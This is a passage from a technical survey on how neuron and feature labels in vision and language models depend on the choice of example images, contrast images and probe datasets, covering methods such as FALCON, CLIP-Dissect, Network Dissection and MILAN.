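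Older methods can also label different parts of a unit's behaviour. For one unit, MILAN's label was "digital signs and fire signs", Network Dissection's was "screen" and CLIP-Dissect's was "aquarium". The linear explanation includes both "coral reef" and "digital clock". For another unit, MILAN's label was "human hands" and CLIP-Dissect's was "lobster". The linear explanation combines crustaceans with wind instruments, which would account for the hands. The three older methods use different numbers of images, vocabularies and models, so these examples don't prove that image selection caused the labels to differ.

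Oikarinen and Weng correlated each unit's real activations with those predicted from its explanation, using the 20% of images held back for testing. In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.377 for explanations built with SigLIP, 0.292 for those built from class names, and 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect. Some of this advantage comes from length, because linear explanations for these units average between four and five concepts, while a CLIP-Dissect label has one. Some also comes from building and testing the explanations with similar models. When the explanations were tested with the original CLIP, the SigLIP score fell from 0.377 to 0.296, which was still the best.

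A stricter test replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. A score of 1 would mean that the network behaved as before, and 0 that the prediction was no better than always using the unit's average. Linear explanations built with SigLIP scored 0.073, and no older method exceeded 0.022. Describing a unit's whole range is therefore better than describing its peak, but it still leaves out nearly everything that affects the output. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many units have no short description.

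Some units need only a short explanation. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the explanations averaged about two concepts, and some units reached correlations above 0.9, one of them with a single concept. For units like that, images that activate the unit less strongly probably add little to what the top images already show.

### Sampled examples for language models

None of these experiments gave a describer different images and compared the resulting descriptions. Earlier research on language models made this comparison with text snippets, and quantile sampling for describers also comes from that research. Paulo and colleagues credit the practice to Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which the describer received snippets from different parts of a feature's activation range.

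Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels for more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, a language model by Google. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature from 40 text snippets. These were either the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, a random sample of those that activate it, or an equal number from each part of the ranking. To score a label, they gave it to a second language model along with 100 snippets that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. In the *detection* test, the model had to identify which snippets activate the feature. In the *fuzzing* test, it had to judge whether the highlighted words were the ones that activate the feature. Labels assigned to the wrong features scored 0.51 on both tests.

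The differences were small. Median fuzzing scores were 0.73 for top examples, 0.76 for random ones and 0.77 for quantile sampling, and detection scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74. Showing 40 snippets instead of 10 had a similar effect, raising the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Top examples scored highest on a third test, which measures how similar a label's wording is to the snippets, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

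A small average change can hide large gains and losses for individual features. One feature's top examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature's top examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. The random sample produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than chance.

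Labels from top examples were better at ruling out snippets that don't activate the feature, but worse at recognising those that activate it weakly. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest examples would not have revealed this weakness. Since these are SAE features in a language model, the results don't show how large the effect would be for neurons in a vision network. Meissen and colleagues later scored different quantile thresholds directly for vision.

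### Whether weak activations are just noise

One could object that a unit's strong responses are its real function and the rest is noise. The food feature and the default labels in ResNet-18's lowest range fit this view, as do results from CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng tested several ways of matching words to activations on ResNet-50's output units, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. Cosine similarity over every probe image found the exact class name for 15.9% of units, while the standard version of CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100 images, found it for 95.0%. They think cosine similarity probably gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

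That result shows that weak activations can make a label worse when a method handles them badly, but not that they carry no information. Another matching rule in the same test used the top 5% of images and still found the right name for 89.8% of units. Output units are also the most favourable case for the objection, because each is trained to detect exactly one class, while units in the middle of a network are not assigned a class.

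The objection also conflates two claims, that weak activations have no describable content and that they have no effect. La Rosa and colleagues tested the second by masking one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking any of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. So even a range that nearly always gets a default label affects the output, though it presumably contains far more positions than the highest range, and each may matter very little. As for content, ranges 3 and 4 in ResNet-18 almost never got default labels. If those activations were random, they should have resembled the activations in the untrained networks.

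Evidence from language-model neurons is mixed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts produce distinct, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activation within the same neuron, so it would make sense to label each range separately. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that categories overlap across ranges and that ranges become more uniform as activation rises. If vision units behave as the second paper describes, a sample of images from the middle of the ranking would contain a mixture of categories.

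A weak activation can also be a partial match rather than noise or a second function. A violin detector that responds at half strength to a cello may be passing on useful information that the object is violin-like. Unit 140, which responds to different kinds of bird, seems to be an example. The best label for such a unit would be a broader phrase, perhaps with a note about what activates it most strongly, rather than a list of separate roles.

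The noise view seems closest to right for activations near zero, which are not always the lowest. Activations in the DenseNet-161 layer can be negative, and the values near zero fall in the third range, where 95% of units had a default label. Only 5% had one in the lowest range, which contains the most negative values. Strongly negative activations in that layer are about as likely to match a specific concept as strongly positive ones, but a selection rule that starts at the highest activation and stops at zero will miss them.

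## Low-activating contrast images in FALCON

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, which labels a unit using both the images that activate it most and images that closely resemble these but barely activate it. FALCON removes from the label any word that describes both sets. A unit that responds to one breed of dog should then get a label about that breed, not just "dog".

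Most of the units come from the last layer of networks trained without class labels, such as SimCLR and DINO. They are ordinary neurons, not SAE features, although Kalibhat and colleagues call them "features".

### From strong images to a list of words

FALCON doesn't write captions. It looks up existing ones and takes them apart:

1. Run ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network and scale each image's list of activations so that the squares add up to 1. The strong images are those on which the unit exceeds a high cutoff, *α*. Skip the unit unless it has more than ten of them.
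2. Crop each strong image to the region that contributes most to the unit's activation.
3. For each crop, use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images from the web.
4. Pull out the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases, drop empty words such as "photo", and score the rest. Keep those that score above 0.08.
5. Find contrast images, extract words from them in the same way but without cropping, and delete those words from the label.

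The score of a word *w* in step 4 is

Score(*w*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ_q maxₚ *C*ʷ(*q*, *p*)

where *T* is the set of strong images and *C*ʷ(*q*, *p*) is CLIP's similarity between image *q* and its *p*-th caption if that caption contains *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. If "corded" occurs in the captions of six out of ten images, each time with a similarity of 0.3, it scores 6 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.18. A high score therefore requires a word to fit well and to fit many of the images.

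### What counts as a contrast image

The contrast set for a unit *u* is

*L* = { *x* in *P* : *h*ᵤ(*x*) < *ε* and ⟨*h*₋ᵤ(*x*), *m*⟩ ≥ 0.7 }

where *P* is the probe dataset, *h*ᵤ(*x*) is the unit's scaled activation on image *x*, and *ε* is the average of that activation over the probe dataset. *h*₋ᵤ(*x*) is the list of all the other units' activations, and *m* is the average of that list over the strong images. In words, the unit must be less active than usual while the rest of the layer looks much as it does on the strong images.

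Bouanani and colleagues use the same idea in their matched negatives, described earlier, but they choose a separate negative for each exemplar and measure similarity with CLIP. FALCON compares images with the average strongly activating image, using the network's own activations, so its choice of contrast images doesn't depend on CLIP.

Kalibhat and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe the contrast images as containing every concept in the strong images except the one the unit encodes. An inner product of 0.7 between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so many other units can also differ in activation. FALCON also treats low activation as the absence of whatever activates the unit, though something in the image may instead suppress it.

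The rule also leaves out a wide range of activations. In the networks that Kalibhat and colleagues compared, *α* was 16 standard deviations above the layer's mean activation, while contrast images must have activations below the unit's own mean. Images in between, like the grilles in the accordion example, can't add words to the description or remove them.

Units with very mixed strong images may get no contrast images at all. The squared length of *m* equals the average inner product over all pairs of strong images, and no image can have an inner product with *m* greater than *m*'s length. An image can therefore reach 0.7 only if that average is at least 0.49. Suppose half of the strong images show one thing and half another, with inner products of 0.8 within each half and 0.1 between the halves. The average is then 0.45 and *m* has a length of 0.67, so no image in any dataset could qualify.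 This means contrast images can't help label some polysemantic units, which are often the hardest to label.

### The komondor unit

The main worked example is a SimCLR unit whose strong images show komondors, large white dogs with coats that hang in cords. Step 4 gives six words:

| Word | Score | Found in contrast images | In final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | yes | no |
| dog | 0.30 | yes | no |
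| shaggy | 0.29 | no | yes |
| coat | 0.26 | no | yes |
| komondor | 0.20 | no | yes |
| corded | 0.16 | no | yes |

Without the contrast step, the top two words would be "white" and "dog", which also fit many photographs that don't activate the unit. The breed's name, "komondor", ranks only fifth, probably because many captions don't use it. If every matching caption had a similarity of 0.37, a score of 0.20 would mean that "komondor" appeared for about half the images.

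Another SimCLR unit responds to ambulances seen from the side. Its contrast images show other vans and vehicles, and the words left after deletion are "ambulance" and "side".

### Should "dog" be deleted?

Deletion is meant to prevent the kind of error that gave the carton unit the label "cat". Bouanani and colleagues found the same problem in an SAE feature whose top images nearly all contain a spider. Methods that use only those images label the feature "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures generated from these labels activate it only weakly. The feature's contrast images show spiders and insects without webs, which points to the right label, "spider web". One of the five images that activate the feature most strongly shows a web with no spider, but a describer could easily treat that image as an exception.

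Close matches also separate similar labels better than arbitrary images do, as with the accordions and pianos. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) uses close matches only to score a finished label, not to remove words from it.

Deleting words that fit the contrast images can make a label worse, because such a word may also be true of everything the unit responds to. The komondor unit's contrast images show dogs without cords. They demonstrate that being a dog isn't enough to activate the unit, but not that it is unnecessary. Testing that would take an image of cords without a dog, such as a string mop, which FALCON doesn't look for. If a mop activates the unit, "dog" was incidental and FALCON was right to delete it. If it doesn't, the unit responds to corded dogs, and the label has lost half of the description.

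Little is lost in this example, because "komondor" implies "dog" to anyone who knows the word. More is lost when no such name remains, since "shaggy, coat, corded" could describe a garment. Phrases can reduce this loss, as in the label for another SimCLR unit, which includes "wild dog" and "brown coat", but that depends on which phrases the captions contain.

The probe dataset also affects which words disappear. Nearly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a unit that prefers one breed has thousands of other dogs as possible contrast images. In a dataset with komondors but no other dogs, the contrast images might be sheep, and "dog" would probably stay. Even in ImageNet, "dog" rules out nearly nine tenths of the images, so it seems uninformative only in comparison with other dogs.

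Bouanani and colleagues call deletion brittle because a word is either kept or removed. "Dog" could fit every strongly activating image but only some of the contrast images and still be deleted. If the 0.08 cutoff also applies to the contrast images, as seems likely, and captions match images with a score of about 0.37, a word would be deleted if it appeared in the captions of little more than a fifth of the contrast images. A method that compared the word's scores on the two sets of images could keep it at a lower rank.

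Deletion doesn't reliably remove generic words either. Kalibhat and colleagues list the most frequent words in FALCON's labels for six networks. "White", "head" and "brown" are each among the top five for four or five of the six. These words may be correct for many units, but contrast evidently doesn't guarantee a specific label.

### What the human raters judged

Kalibhat and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, raters saw a unit's cropped strong images, its contrast images and FALCON's six highest-ranked words, and judged which words fit the strong images and not the contrast images. Three raters judged each word. Of the top-ranked words, 94.6% counted as related, compared with 84.2% of all six. The standard seems lenient, since a word apparently counted as related unless at least two of the three raters rejected it.

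The study also reports recall, the share of related words that FALCON found, but only among the six words shown to raters. Raters couldn't add missing words and didn't see the words FALCON had deleted, so neither figure would have fallen if the contrast step had wrongly removed "dog".

The other study compared labels from FALCON, MILAN and Network Dissection on 115 units. Raters saw each unit's strong and contrast images and chose the label that best described the strong images but not the contrast images. They chose FALCON's label 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%.

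This instruction is nearly the same as the rule FALCON uses to choose its words. MILAN's describer is never given contrast images, and it was trained on summaries people wrote of highly activating images. "Dog" would be a reasonable summary of the komondor pictures, but it would be a wrong answer in this study. The result shows that FALCON is better at the task it was designed for than methods designed for something else, but not that raters would prefer its labels if asked what the unit responds to.

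The 86.4% can't be credited to contrast either, because FALCON also differs from MILAN in how it crops images, where its words come from and how many it gives. Kalibhat and colleagues report no version of FALCON without the contrast step. They swapped only the source of captions. Over 91 units, raters preferred the LAION captions 58.1% of the time, against 41.8% for captions written by BLIP-2, a captioning model.

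### Later tests of FALCON and of contrast

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested labels without raters or contrast images. It used an image generator to make pictures of each label, then measured how often such a picture activated the unit more than an ordinary photograph did. For a useless label, this would happen half the time. On ResNet-18, labels from FALCON and MILAN did little better than that, while labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which picks labels from a dataset's class names, did much better.

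The settings partly explain FALCON's poor result. It normally skips units with too few strongly activating images, or whose strongly activating images differ too much, which left only 27 units across three layers. Kopf and colleagues removed both limits to get 50 units per layer, so FALCON would not normally have produced most of the labels. But it also scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the 27 units that met both limits. Deleting words may contribute to this, since an image generator given "shaggy, coat" without "dog" might draw clothing. The test can't separate that effect from other causes, such as badly matched captions.

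Bouanani and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of contrast. They gave vision-language models nine strong images for each of 200 SAE features, either alone or with nine matched negatives, and asked for three labels per feature. The 600 labels included an average of 529 distinct ones with the negatives and 390 without them. Adding the negatives also significantly improved the correlation between labels and feature activations for all but one of the models, by over 18% in the best case. The prompt changed too, since the models had to name what the negatives lacked, but that instruction is part of the contrast method being tested.

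One of these SAE features bears on a question left open by MILAN's audit of face units, which found some that seemed to respond more to women. The images that strongly activate the feature show women in various settings, and its matched negatives show mostly men. Labels based on both sets focused on women, while labels based only on the strongly activating images were broader, such as human activity. Because the method picks negatives for their low activation, they show only that some very similar pictures of men leave the feature below its average, not how it responds to pictures of men in general.

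In another experiment, Bouanani and colleagues compared ways of using contrast images to choose from a fixed list of labels. All of them turn images and labels into CLIP vectors. Without contrast, the method picks the label closest to the average strong image. A softer version of FALCON's deletion lowers a label's score according to how well it also fits the contrast images. Their own method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, subtracts from each strong image's vector the part it shares with its matched negative:

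*v* = φ(*x*⁺) − *γ* ⟨φ(*x*⁺), φ(*x*⁻)⟩ φ(*x*⁻)

The parameter *γ* sets how much of the shared part is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The table gives two measures for the unit. The first is its average activation on images generated from its label, as a percentage of its maximum activation on the probe dataset. The second is the correlation between label and activation over real images, multiplied by 100.

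| Use of contrast images | Generated pictures, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Generated pictures, SAE | Correlation, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 29.3 |
| Softer deletion | 29.6 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 28.8 |
| Projection, *γ* = 1 | 34.4 | 21.6 | 57.2 | 30.2 |

The softer deletion helped a little on generated pictures and not at all on correlation. This is roughly what we would expect if dropping shared words makes a label fit the strongest responses better but not the rest. Projection did better on both measures, so the contrast images contain useful information, but how much it helps depends heavily on how a method uses it. Neither row tests FALCON itself, which deletes shared words outright and could do better or worse.

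Projection can also remove too much. One SAE feature responds to elephants, and its matched negatives show other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what the two sets share removed much of the animal content, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, the strong images and their negatives were so alike that full projection scored 12.2 on correlation when choosing from the standard diagnoses, compared with 18.3 without contrast images. A very close match can therefore be a worse contrast image, because it may share the thing the unit responds to.

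### Pairs of units

The requirement for more than ten strong images excludes most units. Kalibhat and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% meet it, but the share varied widely between networks with the ResNet-50 design. It was 25.6% for BYOL and 21.9% for SimCLR, both trained without class names, and only 0.7% for the ordinary classifier. In SimCLR, the cutoff for a strong image was 0.34. Since the squares of an image's activations add up to 1, an image can push at most eight of the layer's 2,048 units above that cutoff. A lower cutoff would admit more units, but Kalibhat and colleagues found that those units' images had less in common.

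A unit can be hard to label even when it has enough strongly activating images. In DINO, unit 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms, and unit 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. The images that strongly activate both units show only morels. Those that strongly activate both unit 763 and unit 1007 show coral reefs. FALCON can label such a pair much as it labels one unit, except that the contrast images must activate every unit in the group only weakly. For one of the pairs pictured in the paper, no image met that condition, so FALCON used only the strongly activating images to label it.

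To find such groups, Kalibhat and colleagues list the units above the cutoff for each image and collect the images with the same list. They keep a group if it has more than ten images and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. This yields 293 groups in SimCLR and 91 in the ordinary classifier, some with only one unit. FALCON also uses CLIP to match captions, so this filter partly selects groups that suit its method of description.

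Grouping can't bring in new units at the same cutoff, because if more than ten images strongly activate two units together, each unit has more than ten strong images by itself. Pairs help to interpret units whose strong images are mixed. Covering more of the layer requires a lower cutoff, which Kalibhat and colleagues suggest is workable for groups because a group's images have more in common.

A pair's label also doesn't describe either unit alone. "Morel" is a good name for what units 763 and 1927 do together, but it leaves out the rockets and the corals, and anyone who wants to know what happens when unit 1927 is deleted needs to know about both rockets and morels. Hoang and colleagues handle mixed images by keeping only the strong images for a unit that CLIP scores as most similar. This gives the describer a clear set of images and the unit a clear label, but for unit 1927 it would mean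 choosing between rockets and morels. Labeling pairs keeps both, provided that each kind of image also activates another unit that separates it from the rest.

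## One network labelled from two probe datasets

A selection rule can pick only from the images in the probe dataset, so a new dataset can change a unit's label even when the network and the rule stay the same. For example, if ImageNet contained no mushrooms, DINO's unit 1927 would have seemed to respond only to rockets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how often a label changes by labelling one network with two different probe datasets.

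The network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to recognise scenes. The researchers labelled its units once using ADE20K (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden and contain images in which people have outlined and named objects and their parts.

The labels came from Network Dissection, which matches the top 0.5% of a unit's activations to annotated concepts rather than writing captions. It accepts a match if the IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues note in *Network Dissection* that a unit may match several concepts, but they keep only the best match. The probe dataset supplies the images and the list of concepts. It also determines the activation cutoff, because the top 0.5% is calculated on that dataset.

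### About half the labels changed

Of the 512 units in the layer, 123 scored above 0.04 on both datasets. The main text reports that 60 of these (49%) have very different labels, while the supplement reports 69 (56%). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy or define "very different". The table shows a few of the units.

| Unit | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
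| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 | same |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 | similar |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 | similar |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 | similar |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 | different |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 | different |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 | different |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 | different |

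In the full list of 123 units, deciding whether two labels are similar often takes judgement. Only 24 units got the same word from both datasets. Another eight got two names for one thing, such as "plane" and "airplane". "Runway" and "airplane" count as similar, while "car" and "bus" count as different. Several of the different pairs name things that often appear together, such as "sea" and "boat" or "desk" and "TV monitor", so the unit may respond to a scene that contains both. The pair "pool table" and "horse" is much harder to cover with a single description.

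Some labels also appear suspiciously often. Eleven units got the label "bus" with Pascal. With ADE20K, two of them got the same label, and the rest got labels such as "bookcase", "field" and "tent". Seven units got the label "pool table" with ADE20K, but each got a different label with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor.

The comparison leaves out the other 389 units, including any that passed the threshold on only one dataset. That would also be a large change for someone using the labels, so half may underestimate how often the choice of dataset matters.

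### Two functions, or two labels for one?

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the simplest explanation, that many of these units are polysemantic, doesn't account for the changes. If unit 239 were polysemantic, for example, it might respond to both horses and pool tables, with each dataset bringing out one of the two. They scored each unit's two labels on both datasets, and in only 7 of the 69 units did both labels pass 0.04 on the same dataset. One of the seven is unit 383, which scores 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20K. For unit 239, "horse" scores 0.011 on ADE20K and "pool table" scores zero on Pascal.

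That conclusion seems too strong, partly because the two datasets use different names for the same things. Eighteen of the 69 units have "bus", "airplane" or "train" as their Pascal label, and all eighteen score zero for that label on ADE20K, which uses "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" instead. The units therefore probably score zero because ADE20K has no concepts with the Pascal names, rather than because they ignore the objects. Broden is supposed to merge synonyms across its sources, but it evidently missed these.

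The missing names don't explain why the labels changed. "Autobus" was available on ADE20K, but another label was chosen, so the score for "autobus" can't have been higher than the chosen label's. It could still have passed the threshold. Unit 309 is labelled "bus" on Pascal and "washer" on ADE20K, with a score of 0.109 for "washer", so its ADE20K score for "autobus" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.109.

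The other problem is that a rare concept can't score well, however closely a unit tracks it. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions by construction. If a concept covers a fraction *p* of all positions, the best possible score is

IoU = *p* / 0.005 when *p* is at most 0.005

because the shared area can't exceed *p* and the combined area can't be less than 0.005. To reach 0.04, a concept must cover at least 0.02% of the dataset. For ADE20K that is the area of about four whole images, or forty images in which a horse fills a tenth of the picture. A perfect horse detector would fail the test on a dataset with fewer horses than that. Without knowing how much of ADE20K shows horses, we can't tell whether unit 239's score of 0.011 is a poor match or close to the maximum.

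Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences in frequency caused the labels to change. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's, or about 1,200 images compared with 100. The same kind of scene can also look different in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

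How often a concept appears in the dataset also affects the cutoff. Suppose a unit responds strongly to horses and half as strongly to green felt. If the dataset has many horses, they fill the top 0.5% of positions and the felt falls below the cutoff. With very few horses, the cutoff drops until the felt is above it, and the unit is labelled "pool table". The second dataset would then reveal a secondary behaviour without anyone sampling lower activations. This would fit both of unit 239's labels, but nobody has shown that the unit works this way.

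Both labels may also be wrong, and the unit may respond to some texture or outline that horses share with pool tables. Showing the unit many pictures of each would test this directly. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could do this. Like CoSy, it tests a proposed label on generated pictures. It counts how many of them activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one ResNet-18 unit, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated pictures for the first label passed, compared with 98% for the second. For unit 239, high scores for both horses and pool tables would be good evidence that it is polysemantic after all.

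### Different images or different words?

Switching from ADE20K to Pascal changed the images, the outlines and the available names at the same time. A captioning model needs neither outlines nor a fixed list of names, so replacing Network Dissection with a captioner should remove some of the changes in labels. "Autobus" and "bus" would certainly merge, and "car" and "bus" might both become "vehicles". The choice of images would still affect the labels, because a captioner shown only horses won't write "pool table".

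Changing only the annotations can change many of the labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin kept the ADE20K images and concept names but replaced the human-drawn outlines with ones from a segmentation model. They used the method that gives each unit a formula for each of five activation ranges. In the highest range, the human and machine outlines led to the same labels 56% of the time, compared with 70% to 91% in the other four.

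Many of the mismatches were mild, such as "CD player" and "video player". About 19% of the concepts in that range were swapped for ones that rarely or never appear in the same images. This is well below the half that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, though the two figures come from different labelling methods.

The list of names affects the description even when the images and outlines stay the same. One unit in the same network seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no such concepts, so the unit's formula used names like "trade name" and "brand". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and scored higher. A captioner would presumably have written "shop windows" without needing this addition.

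CLIP-Dissect comes closest to testing the effect of the images alone, because its word list doesn't depend on the probe dataset. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, whose correct names are known, and changed the probe images while keeping the words fixed. The table gives the similarity between the label and the true class name when the method chose from 20,000 common words, and the share of units it named exactly right when it chose from the 1,000 class names.

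| Probe dataset | Similarity to class name | Exact class name |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.366 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.395 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 0.526 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 0.523 | 95.4% |

These figures show the minimum share of labels that changed. If 95.0% of units are labelled correctly with one dataset and 70.5% with another, at least 24.5% must have changed labels. Between ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, the minimum is 48.8%. Dataset size doesn't explain the differences, since Broden has more images than ImageNet's validation set and CIFAR-100's training set has the same number. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images made almost no difference, so the unfamiliar images did little harm when the familiar ones were also present.

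The minimum for Broden is a useful comparison because Broden includes both ADE20K and Pascal. Even with a fixed vocabulary and units that each have one correct label, the choice of images changed nearly a quarter of the labels, and possibly more. Units in the middle of a network have no single correct label, so their labels could well be less stable.

CLIP-Dissect may also depend less on the probe images than a captioner would. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The method compares how well each word fits many images, so it can choose "heron" if that word fits the dolphin pictures that activate the unit most slightly better than it fits other pictures, whereas a captioner given the same pictures would write "dolphins".

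Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a test in which the words stayed fixed. They used TCAV, a method that learns a direction in a layer's activations from images with and without a concept. For 32 concepts found in both datasets, they learned one direction from ADE20K and one from Pascal. Each direction recognised its concept well in its own dataset, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is weaker evidence than the low similarity suggests, because quite different directions can separate the same two groups of images in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The test also concerned directions learned from concepts, not labels given to existing units.

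In one study of a language model, people could describe neurons in any words they liked. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT seemed to share a simple concept. When they ran the same model on a second dataset, the top sentences suggested a different concept, and a collection of books suggested a third. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes such illusions partly to the choice of dataset and partly to looking only at the strongest inputs. If so, wider sampling within one dataset might have shown that the first reading was incomplete.

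A captioner would probably give stable labels more often than Network Dissection did, since it avoids the problems with names and outlines. The changes from "pool table" to "horse" would probably remain, because they depend on what is in the pictures. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving a captioner each vision unit's top images from two datasets. La Rosa and Gilpin ran units from a Places365 network on six more datasets, but they compared only how well the formulas scored, not whether the formulas changed.

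### Labels that change when the images look the same

Labels can change even when a person would see no difference between the two probe datasets. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) very slightly altered 4% of Broden's images (2,532 of 63,296), which changed Network Dissection's label for one unit from "bus" to "bed". Altering about 2% of Places365 images (800 of 36,500) changed MILAN's label for the same unit from "buses" to "beds".

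They designed these alterations to change that unit's label, so the result shows what a dishonest supplier of probe images could do. Random noise is a better guide to ordinary variation. When they added noise to every probe image that was too faint to notice, about 6% of Network Dissection's labels and about 29% of MILAN's changed for the last convolutional layer of a network trained on Places365. With noise two and a half times as strong, which was still hard to see, 18% and 42% changed.

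MILAN's figures are higher partly because its labels are free text. Srivastava and colleagues counted a MILAN label as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold they set by hand, so some of the changes may only be rephrasings. MILAN also relies on just the fifteen top-ranked images, and a little noise can change that ranking. Network Dissection uses every image location above its activation cutoff, so a few swapped images should affect its labels less.

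In Network Dissection, adding faint noise to the images changes far fewer labels than switching from ADE20K to Pascal. Much of the difference between the two datasets' results must therefore come from the content of the images, along with the names and outlines. For MILAN, one would need to know how many labels change under faint noise before attributing the remaining changes to a new dataset.

### Should the probe dataset match the training data?

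Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images, and warn that a label holds only for images like those in the probe dataset. CLIP-Dissect's results support the recommended choice of dataset, since ImageNet images produced by far the best labels for a network trained on ImageNet.

They suggest a way to measure the resemblance without concept annotations. The method resets the network's final layer and retrains it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer should reproduce them better when the probe images are closer to the training data. For the Places365 network, it agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. Pascal's lower figure may partly reflect its size, since it has only half as many images to retrain on. A bird classifier probed with bird photographs reached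 89.3%.

By this measure, ADE20K is the better match, so "pool table" should describe unit 239's usual behaviour better than "horse". "Horse" has the higher IoU score, 0.171 against 0.069, but scores from two datasets aren't comparable because the highest score a concept can reach depends on how much of the dataset it covers. Picking the label with the higher score would favour concepts whose share of the pixels allows a higher score.

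La Rosa and Gilpin labelled a bird-species classifier using ADE20K, a badly mismatched dataset, and got "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the ADE20K labels at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for labels based on bird photographs and a vocabulary suited to birds. La Rosa and Gilpin call the pool tables and cars hallucinations of the network and advise against using an unrelated dataset.

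"Pool table" is a good description of what the unit does on ADE20K, because its score of 0.328 is over six times the average for that activation range. It was bound to do badly with the raters, who were judging whether a concept helps with the network's task, since it is useless for explaining how the network tells two sparrows apart. But the unit's behaviour on ADE20K is what matters if someone points a bird-identification app at their living room, and bird photographs would never reveal it.

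Following the advice would also have defeated the purpose of MILAN's audit of networks trained on blurred faces, because the audit needed unblurred probe images. It would defeat any attempt to find out what a network does with images its designers didn't plan for.

A probe dataset that matches the training data also shares its coincidences. If nearly every boat in the training images is on water, the same will be true of the probe images, and neither set can show whether a unit responds to the boat or to the water. Two units in the Places365 network have this problem. They are labelled "water" and "sea" when probed with ADE20K, but "boat" when probed with Pascal. A few hundred photographs of boats on trailers would help to settle which label is right, because they are unlike most of the network's training images.

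For most purposes, it seems sensible to start with images that resemble the training data, because they show what a unit does in normal use. A second label from images unlike the training data can show what else activates it. Each label needs the name of its dataset, because a reader learns more about unit 239 from "pool table on ADE20K, horse on Pascal" than from either label alone.

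## Pooled probe datasets in Describe-and-Dissect

Unit 239 looks like a pool-table unit on one dataset and a horse unit on another. Bai and colleagues avoid choosing between datasets by ranking all their images together in Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), the captioning method that did slightly worse than the word "depictions" on MILAN's annotations.

### Whole photographs and crops in one ranking

DnD's pool starts with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, most of which show a single object, and Broden's 63,000 or so images, which include scenes and close-ups of textures. For each unit, Bai and colleagues take the images that activate it most, cut out the regions where it is strongly active, and add these crops to the pool. They then rank the combined pool by mean activation and use the top images as the exemplars.

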